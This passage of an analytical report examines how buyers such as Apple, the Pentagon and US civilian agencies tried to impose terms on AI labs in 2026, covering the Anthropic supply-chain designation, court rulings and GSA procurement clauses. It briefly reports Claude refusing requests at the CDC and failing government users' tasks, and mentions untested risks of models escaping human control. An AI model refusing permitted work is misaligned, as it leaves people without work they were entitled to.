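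Google also gave up the chance to learn from Siri users' requests, which might have been valuable. But refusing Apple's terms would not have given Google that data, because Apple could have taken the work elsewhere or kept delaying.

Apple can also check that Google is complying. If Google changed the software without permission, Apple's devices should refuse to connect.

This method would not work for most conditions on how Gemini is developed. A server can prove which software it is running, but not that Google gave an outside body two months to test Gemini before its release. To verify that, Apple would need confirmation from the evaluator or access to Google's records.

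Apple also has less reason to want such a condition. Few people would blame Apple if a criminal used Gemini through Google's own app to plan a cyberattack, though they would if Siri leaked their messages.

### How easily Apple could leave Google

Apple has made Siri fairly easy to connect to other labs' models. ChatGPT is still available in the new Siri app, and users can switch to it at any time (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 2026). MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes code in iOS 27 that would let Claude appear in Siri in the same way. The code shows that Apple has prepared for this option, but doesn't prove that it has a contract with Anthropic.

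If the agreement with Google ended, Siri might keep working for some time. Four of the models run without Google's servers, although Apple's right to keep using them depends on unpublished contract terms. Siri would be most likely to lose AFM Cloud Pro. In Apple's tests, people's overall satisfaction with that model's text answers was only about 10% higher than with those of AFM Cloud, the next model down, but the gap could be larger on the demanding tasks AFM Cloud Pro is meant for.

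The harder problem would be replacing Gemini when Apple trained its next models. Anthropic had reportedly asked for more money, and Apple and OpenAI are now suing each other. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, accusing them of using stolen trade secrets to develop hardware (JURIST, *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI countersued on 27 November (CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*), alleging that Apple sets up departing employees to face such accusations.

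Apple's lawsuit does not challenge the ChatGPT agreement, so the two companies can remain partners while they fight over hardware. But OpenAI plans to sell its own devices, so relying on OpenAI for Siri's main model would be a considerable risk for Apple.

Apple might have more influence over labs that want to appear in Siri under their own names. It could require an outside safety evaluation of any model it offers there, much as a cloud company could for its marketplace. If a place in Siri brought Anthropic a million subscribers at $20 a month, it would be worth $240 million a year, or about 0.35% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would probably pay for an evaluation to get that business but would be unlikely to delay every new Claude model by two months.

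## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its use limits

Apple asked Google for stricter terms on its users' data, but the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its last limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department moved its work to other labs and tried to stop its contractors from using Claude.

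### From a contract to an ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the largely undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

By January 2026, Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the military, allowing the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It kept two use limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

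In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every use limit and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept two.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in all of the department's contracts for AI services. Officials could therefore no longer easily give up the term in exchange for a lower price.

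Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its use limits. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

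Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The two sides were still negotiating. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the department, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to the California court, the department's chief information officer ordered its staff on 5 March to remove Claude within 180 days.

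### Why neither side gave way

Anthropic thought that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might legally buy the location records of a million people and have a model write a profile of each one. Before AI, no official could have read all those records, so legislators had little reason to ban such profiling. A contract that allowed any lawful use would permit it, but Anthropic's limit would probably rule it out.

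Amodei also said he respected the department's expertise in running its operations, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth argued that the government, not a supplier, must decide which lawful operations the military carries out. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If so, the department was arguing mainly about who decides.

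Michael gave a more practical reason in a memo of 2 March. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He later said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. He was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

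The department had good reason not to want to call a supplier during an operation, but the disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. If officials had broken a limit, Claude would have kept working, and Anthropic might never have found out.

Claude can also refuse a request because of how Anthropic trained it. It did so in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Removing a limit from the contract would not have prevented such refusals, so Michael's fear was a better argument for testing the model than for the "any lawful use" term. The department and its cloud suppliers already tested each new version of Claude before using it.

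Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces uncertainty whenever a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty exists even if the supplier never uses that control, because officers have to plan around what the supplier might do with the next version.

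### What the contract was worth

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's demand, so the agreement could have supplied about 0.5% of it. By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in $200 million, the agreement's full value, in a little over a day.

Anthropic also sold Claude to the military through contractors such as the software company Palantir, so its total defence revenue may have been higher. Even if it was five times as high, losing it would have cost Anthropic about 2.7% of its revenue that quarter, which the company's growth would have replaced within weeks.

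The department's purchases therefore gave it little leverage. If a company that spent $100 million a year on Claude had told Anthropic to drop its founding principles, Anthropic would probably have refused and might have helped it switch to another supplier.

### A threat to Anthropic's other business

The department's power came from its authority over other companies. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Amazon and Google, which distribute Claude and supply much of Anthropic's computing, are both military contractors.

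Cloud marketplaces carried 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026. At that share, they brought in about $2.3 billion in the first quarter, roughly 90 times as much as the department's agreement was worth over the same period. If Anthropic had seen a 1% chance of losing those sales for a year, its expected loss would have been about $90 million, almost as much as a year of the agreement. This estimate leaves out the computing, which would have been harder to replace.

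| Measure | What it did or threatened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the agreement | Cost Anthropic up to $200m over two years | Anthropic accepted that the department could choose its suppliers |
| President's order | Stopped all federal agencies from using Claude | California court blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | California court blocked it |
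| Designation under the older law, section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | California court set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law, section 4713 | Removed Claude from the department's systems and its contractors' work for it | D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| Defense Production Act | Would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Hegseth only threatened it |

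An ordinary customer could have used only the first of these measures. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the department invoked a rarely used security law although it could have ended the relationship through normal purchasing procedures.

The threats also contradicted each other. Using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. The department also wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months despite the supposed danger. This suggests that officials chose each measure partly to put pressure on Anthropic. It doesn't prove that the department's concerns were invented, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

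### How customers and partners reacted

Civilian agencies obeyed the president almost at once. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. Treasury stopped using Claude within a week. Apparently, they either relied on Claude much less than the military did or were willing to accept more disruption.

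The large cloud companies kept selling Claude to their other customers. Cloud marketplaces accounted for a slightly higher share of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that neither Amazon nor Google took Hegseth's announcement literally. Both had a strong financial reason to wait for the courts, since cutting Anthropic off would have lost them distribution fees and a huge computing customer.

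Military contractors have been in a harder position. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Suppose an engineering firm does a tenth of its work for the military. The surviving designation lets it use Claude for the rest, but it would have to prove that it didn't use Claude for any military work. Banning Claude throughout the firm might be cheaper. Anthropic could then lose all of the firm's business, even though the designation only rules out the tenth that is military.

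Four technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warning of the burden on companies that would have to comply and of harm to the technology sector (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting it, in their personal capacities, even though their employers stood to gain Anthropic's military work.

Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic had earlier given the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions. Anthropic had a legal reason to stress its losses, and outsiders can't check the figure. A $2 billion loss would be ten times the agreement's maximum payment, but only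 about 6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled over the same period.

Parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's models again. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill in computer security, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Other labs apparently could not yet match Mythos, which made officials more willing to work with Anthropic despite the dispute.

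### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each designation rested on a different law. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the wider bans and the designation made under the older law. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to a later Anthropic brief.

Lin issued the final ruling on 27 August. Section 3252, which Congress enacted after a 2010 warning about attacks on military technology, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description. Its models were no riskier than any other lab's, and the government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military installed it.

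She also found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's politics when they announced their measures. The court also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, and that section 3252 does not allow the government to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier.

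This removed the largest part of the threat. Amazon and Google could work with Anthropic without risking their military contracts, as long as they kept Claude out of work that the other designation covered. Lin did not require the department to buy Claude, and Anthropic had not asked for that.

### The appeals court ruling

The other designation rested on section 4713, part of a 2018 law that lets the government exclude risky suppliers. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear a direct challenge to such an exclusion. In April, it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

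Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao seemed sympathetic to the government at the hearing in May. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies to every frontier model, including those that replaced Claude, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular was a risk.

On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion, No. 26-1049, in detail. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but said the law depends on a supplier's actions, whether or not it means any harm.

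Anthropic argued that it has no way to switch off an installed model. The majority answered that the military needs new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. This point about long-term dependence is reasonable, because a lab could train its next model to refuse a task that the current one performs, and the military might not discover this until testing or later.

But the same reasoning applies to any lab, since OpenAI and Google also decide what their next models will refuse. Anthropic differed in openly insisting on two limits, which gave the government a reason to think it might build more restrictions into later versions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the court noted several occasions when Claude had already failed to do what government users asked.

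The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. They agreed that the Constitution protects the company's public advocacy, but found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. This was their sharpest disagreement with Lin, who had examined the same dispute and found that officials wanted to make an example of the company. The two designations were made under different laws, which can explain why one fell and the other survived, but not why the judges saw the government's motives so differently.

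### Judge Henderson's warning

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" next to words such as "sabotage", so she thought the word covered only deliberate deception or subversion. Anthropic had told the government openly which uses it would not allow, and she did not think Congress meant to treat an honest refusal as a security threat.

She also wrote that, under the majority's reading, the lab that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same designation.

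If she is right, the replacement suppliers have less freedom than Anthropic had when it signed in 2025. A lab that refuses now knows that one appeals court has allowed the government's response to Anthropic's refusal, which Anthropic could not have known when it refused. The threat of another designation could be enough, because a lab may drop a limit before anyone asks.

The Pentagon now splits its work among several labs, which would usually weaken a buyer's leverage over each one. But the Pentagon can spend very little with a lab and still use designation to threaten its sales to military contractors. The strength of that threat depends on how much business the lab does with those contractors.

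The warning may prove too pessimistic if the full D.C. Circuit overturns the ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November, and the designation stays in force in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

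### How long it took to replace Claude

The department is a rare example of a very large user that had to change its main model by a fixed date. Its 180-day period ended at the start of September. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported what Michael told journalists on 10 September about the department's progress.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the removal order | Progress |
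|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 0 | Department orders the removal of Claude |
| 1 September | 180 | Deadline |
| 10 September | 189 | Michael estimates that about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| 30 September | 209 | Date by which Michael expects the rest to move |

Michael said work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, had moved "months ago". Users of Maven now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

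The switch therefore took about seven months, slightly longer than the department had allowed. This was far slower than Replit's move to OpenAI, but in line with what most executives in IBM's survey expected for their core systems. It was quick for classified military software, since the department had taken 18 months just to vet Anthropic for a top-secret clearance.

Michael's 90% is hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. It could be a share of systems, users or work. The remaining tenth could also include the systems that were hardest to move, in which case more than a tenth of the work was left.

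He said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the switch as a success. The military was also comparing new models with the versions of Claude it already had, and Anthropic's latest models might have done better.

One official was less positive, telling Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. The comparison is therefore mostly between two sets of tools, and provides little evidence that the military chose worse models.

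Michael regretted that the Pentagon had relied on only one model, and said he would have wanted several even without the dispute. If OpenAI now refused a term, the department could move some of its work to Grok or Gemini much faster than it could have replaced Claude in March.

### What the replacement suppliers agreed to

Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so it also applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI. On 24 February he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, followed by ChatGPT and Grok.

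OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The agreement allowed lawful uses but reportedly came with a "safety layer". In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". His judgement should be treated with some caution, because he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. After criticism, OpenAI revised the agreement within days to add wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

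That revision suggests the department would accept some written limits. It may have objected less to the subject of Anthropic's limits than to a supplier forbidding something legal. If OpenAI's wording forbids only surveillance that is already illegal, it adds little beyond the ability to allege a breach of contract. The wording would matter much more if it ruled out lawful surveillance, such as profiling people from purchased location data.

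A lab can also protect people without a use limit by training a model to refuse certain requests, running filters on the computers that host it, or keeping staff involved in how the customer uses it. The "any lawful use" term doesn't obviously rule out these measures. But a department that feared Claude might refuse a task during an operation would presumably object if ChatGPT did the same.

As far as Anthropic can tell, its refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses, but it did not keep other frontier models out. The refusal also made the issue public, and OpenAI might have had less reason to revise its terms without the argument over Anthropic's.

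### Whether substitutes would help a buyer that wanted more safety

The Pentagon did not persuade Anthropic to drop its use limits, but it still got the term it wanted because other capable labs would accept it. A buyer that wants more safety could use the same method by writing a condition into all its contracts, setting a deadline and moving to whichever labs agree.

This should work about as well for conditions on deployment. A hospital that wants its model to keep detailed records of every answer needs only one good lab to agree, and its patients are no worse off if other labs refuse. The lab that agrees gains a customer, as OpenAI and xAI gained military users, and can charge for the extra work.

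Switching labs works much less well as a way to enforce conditions on development. Suppose a buyer wants to prevent the release of untested models. If it moves from Anthropic to a lab that accepts outside testing, its own software will run on a tested model, but Anthropic can still release untested models to everyone else.

Suppose there are four suitable labs, and each independently has a 30% chance of accepting a demand. The Pentagon needed only one lab to accept, and the chance that at least one does is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Someone who wants every frontier model tested before release needs all four to accept, and the chance of that is less than 1% (0.3⁴). The labs' decisions would not be independent, since one lab's acceptance could make the others more or less willing, but the difference would still be large.

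Unlike outside testing, letting the military use a finished model for more purposes does not delay a release, though it may upset the lab's staff and other customers. For a $200 million contract, a competitor therefore has more reason to accept an "any lawful use" term than to accept outside testing.

A large government could get around this by using its power over contractors. If the Pentagon told its suppliers to use only labs that test every model before release, it would put much more of the labs' revenue at risk than its own purchases do, and labs might well change their general practice. It could write the rule into its contracts and apply it equally to every lab, without designating any of them a security threat. The rule would not cover contractors' unrelated commercial work, which would limit the pressure on labs but make the rule easier to defend in court.

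The 2018 law would be a less certain tool for this purpose. The D.C. Circuit allowed its use against Anthropic, which might restrict what Claude does for the military. A secretary who wanted to exclude a lab for refusing outside tests would have to argue that an untested model could fail or leak information in the department's own systems. That argument is plausible for a model with access to classified data, but it would be much weaker if the real aim was to stop the lab from releasing a dangerous model to the public.

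## US civilian purchasing rules that apply to every supplier

Since 2025, US civilian agencies have set purchasing rules that apply to all their AI suppliers, mainly to control political bias and the use of government data. A buyer can use such rules to get every lab to change, because no lab can win its business on easier terms. The Pentagon instead got its "any lawful use" term by moving to labs that would accept it.

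### What a common rule changes

Suppose civilian agencies buy equally from four labs, and each lab makes $50 million a year from them that it couldn't earn elsewhere. The agencies want outside tests before every release. Testing and delayed sales would cost each lab $20 million a year. A lab that accepted alone would also lose $60 million as customers moved to rivals that released sooner, so it would refuse. If the agencies required the tests from all four labs, customers would have no faster rival to move to, so each lab would accept the $20 million loss to keep the $50 million.

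However, the rule covers only the agencies' own purchases. A lab could give up federal sales, release early and take customers from the other three labs. It would lose $50 million and save $20 million, so it would come out ahead if those customers brought in more than $30 million.

This problem doesn't arise with most deployment conditions. A lab that refuses to protect federal data gains no advantage with private customers, because their service stays the same either way.

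### The neutrality order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. First, a model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Second, it must be politically neutral, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

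A lab can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, although the word "developed" makes the rule sound like a condition on how models are developed. The lab could probably also write a separate system prompt for federal users and leave its commercial service unchanged.

New contracts must include the two principles. If a supplier breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system.

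The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from suppliers:

- the rules on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results
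- guides for users
- a way to report biased answers

An agency may also ask about bias tests, safety filters or changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It should, where practicable, avoid demanding a model's parameters. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) objected that OMB lets suppliers evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. OMB's text supports both criticisms, since it doesn't require an outside test and agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable, and can wait until just before extending them. When an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn also depends on whether the lab cooperates.

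### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, went further in a draft clause. It released the clause on 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies, and it overrode any conflicting commercial terms. But it did not require suppliers to retrain a model. A lab might therefore have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked questions about viruses, but could have kept refusals trained into the model. The Electronic Frontier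 Foundation's objection that companies would have to disable safeguards applies mainly to such filters.

The draft also banned training on government data and strictly limited human review of it. Like Apple's privacy terms, these rules protect users but make it harder for a lab to notice misuse.

Agencies could test the deployed system at any time with their own benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, and suspend it until the supplier fixed any problems. A supplier had seven days to report a change that materially weakened safety guardrails.

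Other terms would have made switching easier. Suppliers had to let agencies export their data in open formats and make reasonable efforts to give them 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. They also had to explain model routing decisions, and these explanations could reveal a fallback that sent blocked questions to a less careful model.

After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version on 17 June and asked for comments by 3 August. The official notice is GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The law firm Crowell compared the two drafts in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026):

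| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Government's right to use the model | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of the contract |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must favour US-controlled models but may use some foreign components |
| Neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Required, without that example |
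| Liability for removal costs after a neutrality breach | No cap or period to fix the problem | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem |
| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose them, or a model's parameters |

PSC, an association of federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. But PSC (2026) said the obligations that contractors would have to pass on to open-weight developers were unworkable. Such a developer may have no contract with the company running its model, so the contractor may have nobody to hold to the terms. Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

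GSA issued the clause around 1 October as a "deviation", which lets it use the new terms before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the effective date and reports that GSA made some of the changes industry groups wanted.

### Why labs sold to the government for a dollar

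In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency. It announced a $1 offer from Anthropic six days later and added Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency on 21 August.

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under GSA's AI offers, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. At $1 each, 120 orders would bring in $120. If a lab stood to lose only that revenue, it would refuse a condition that required an hour of legal work, because the work would cost more than the orders brought in.

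The labs evidently expected more than this. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the programme had started partnerships with dozens of federal organisations and helped agencies plan for continued use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to charging for usage. GSA announced in September that OpenAI would give agencies 50% off for 27 months, with no minimum spend. OpenAI also accepted GSA's AI terms as part of the agreement.

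Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. To save that much at 40% off, the government would have to spend $1.5 billion. If the estimate covers the whole term, which ends in January 2029, Anthropic would receive about $670 million a year. That is nearly seven times the yearly maximum under its Pentagon agreement, but about 1% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

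Government customers may also help a lab's reputation. Anthropic says agencies can use Claude for their most sensitive unclassified work, which might reassure a bank or a hospital. Political standing is harder to measure, but a lab that fears export controls or new regulation has good reason to want friendly officials. Anthropic had a particular reason to stay useful to civilian agencies while it fought the Pentagon in court. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes Anthropic's relations with officials elsewhere in the government as apparently solid.

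The low prices also created a risk for the government. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, argued that staff would get used to the tools and that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal". So far the evidence is mixed. An agency whose ChatGPT use under the $1 offer would have cost $10 million at normal prices would now pay $5 million for the same use. But OpenAI's 50% discount is well above the roughly 30% it gave Replit, and agencies still have cheap alternatives. GSA's *Buy SI* price list, updated on 25 November, still lists Gemini at 47 cents per agency until February 2027 and xAI's Grok at 42 cents until March.

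### Agencies that wanted Mythos

Cheap alternatives were little help to agencies that wanted Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. In March, a court blocked the president's ban on Claude, so civilian agencies could do business with Anthropic again. "Every agency except War wants to," an administration official said in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

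But OMB was only examining Mythos and was not giving agencies access to it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks, also lacked access in April, although the National Security Agency had it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The confusion lasted into June. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) drew on five anonymous sources. One said agencies' technology chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used Mythos, and blamed the White House's cyber office. With no guidance from the White House, Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs itself. Another source was less concerned, because agencies would still have to confirm and fix every flaw Mythos found, and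 added that the cyber office had sometimes lobbied for wider access.

Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos because the model could also help attackers, but these officials mostly blamed their own government for the delay. The demand was real, though probably uneven. Anthropic later said that a federal security team used Mythos to find and fix a serious flaw in about two days, a month after human testers had missed it. The example comes from the seller, but it shows why a technology chief would object to losing the model.

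A rule for all suppliers works only if the buyer is willing to go without a product that breaks it. Suppose GSA required outside testing and Anthropic refused to delay a successor to Mythos for it. Agencies would probably ask for an exemption, especially if attackers might soon have a similar model. The buyer would have the least leverage over a model with rare and dangerous abilities, the kind that most needs testing.

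### Whether the same rules could require safety testing

The order, OMB's guidance and GSA's drafts mostly concern neutrality, rights of use and data protection. None of them requires a lab to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. The closest provisions cover the cards that describe known risks and, in the March draft, safety benchmarks and notice of weaker guardrails. These mainly inform agencies about the product they are buying, and none would delay a public release.

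Adding a safety condition would be fairly easy in principle. OMB could add an outside evaluator's report on dangerous capabilities to the documents that agencies must request. The contracts already provide a way to collect documents and to pass duties on to a lab that sells through a reseller.

An order that President Trump signed in 2026 encourages labs to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before public release. GSA could turn this into a development condition by buying only from labs that submit every such model. The condition would have to cover all of a lab's frontier models. Otherwise, the lab could sell the government a reviewed model while releasing an unreviewed one to the public.

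Federal sales might not be enough to make labs agree to a review that delays a release. If those sales supply 1% of a lab's revenue, the lab has a financial reason to accept the delay only if waiting would lose it less than 1% of its revenue. The threshold is lower if the lab could resell the computing capacity that federal customers would have used. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 15%. Releasing it 30 days late would cost about 1.2% of a year's revenue (15% × 30 ÷ 365), slightly more than the 1% from federal sales. The lab might still agree to protect its political standing, or if the review were shorter.

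The penalties would also have to be larger. The June draft would cap a supplier's liability for removal costs at a percentage of the contract's value, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). If that value were the 47 cents an agency pays for Gemini, even a 100% cap would limit Google's liability to 47 cents. Suspension or exclusion from later contracts would matter far more to a lab.

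A condition on public releases would also need firmer authority. Under the neutrality order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A later administration could replace the order, and GSA could rewrite its clause, so a lab facing an expensive condition might wait for a change rather than comply.

A lab opposing a common rule would also have more allies than Anthropic had when it refused the Pentagon's terms, because the rule would burden every supplier. Industry has already persuaded GSA to narrow its clause once, removing the broad licence that had worried defenders of use limits. But suppliers could use the same comment process to weaken a testing requirement.
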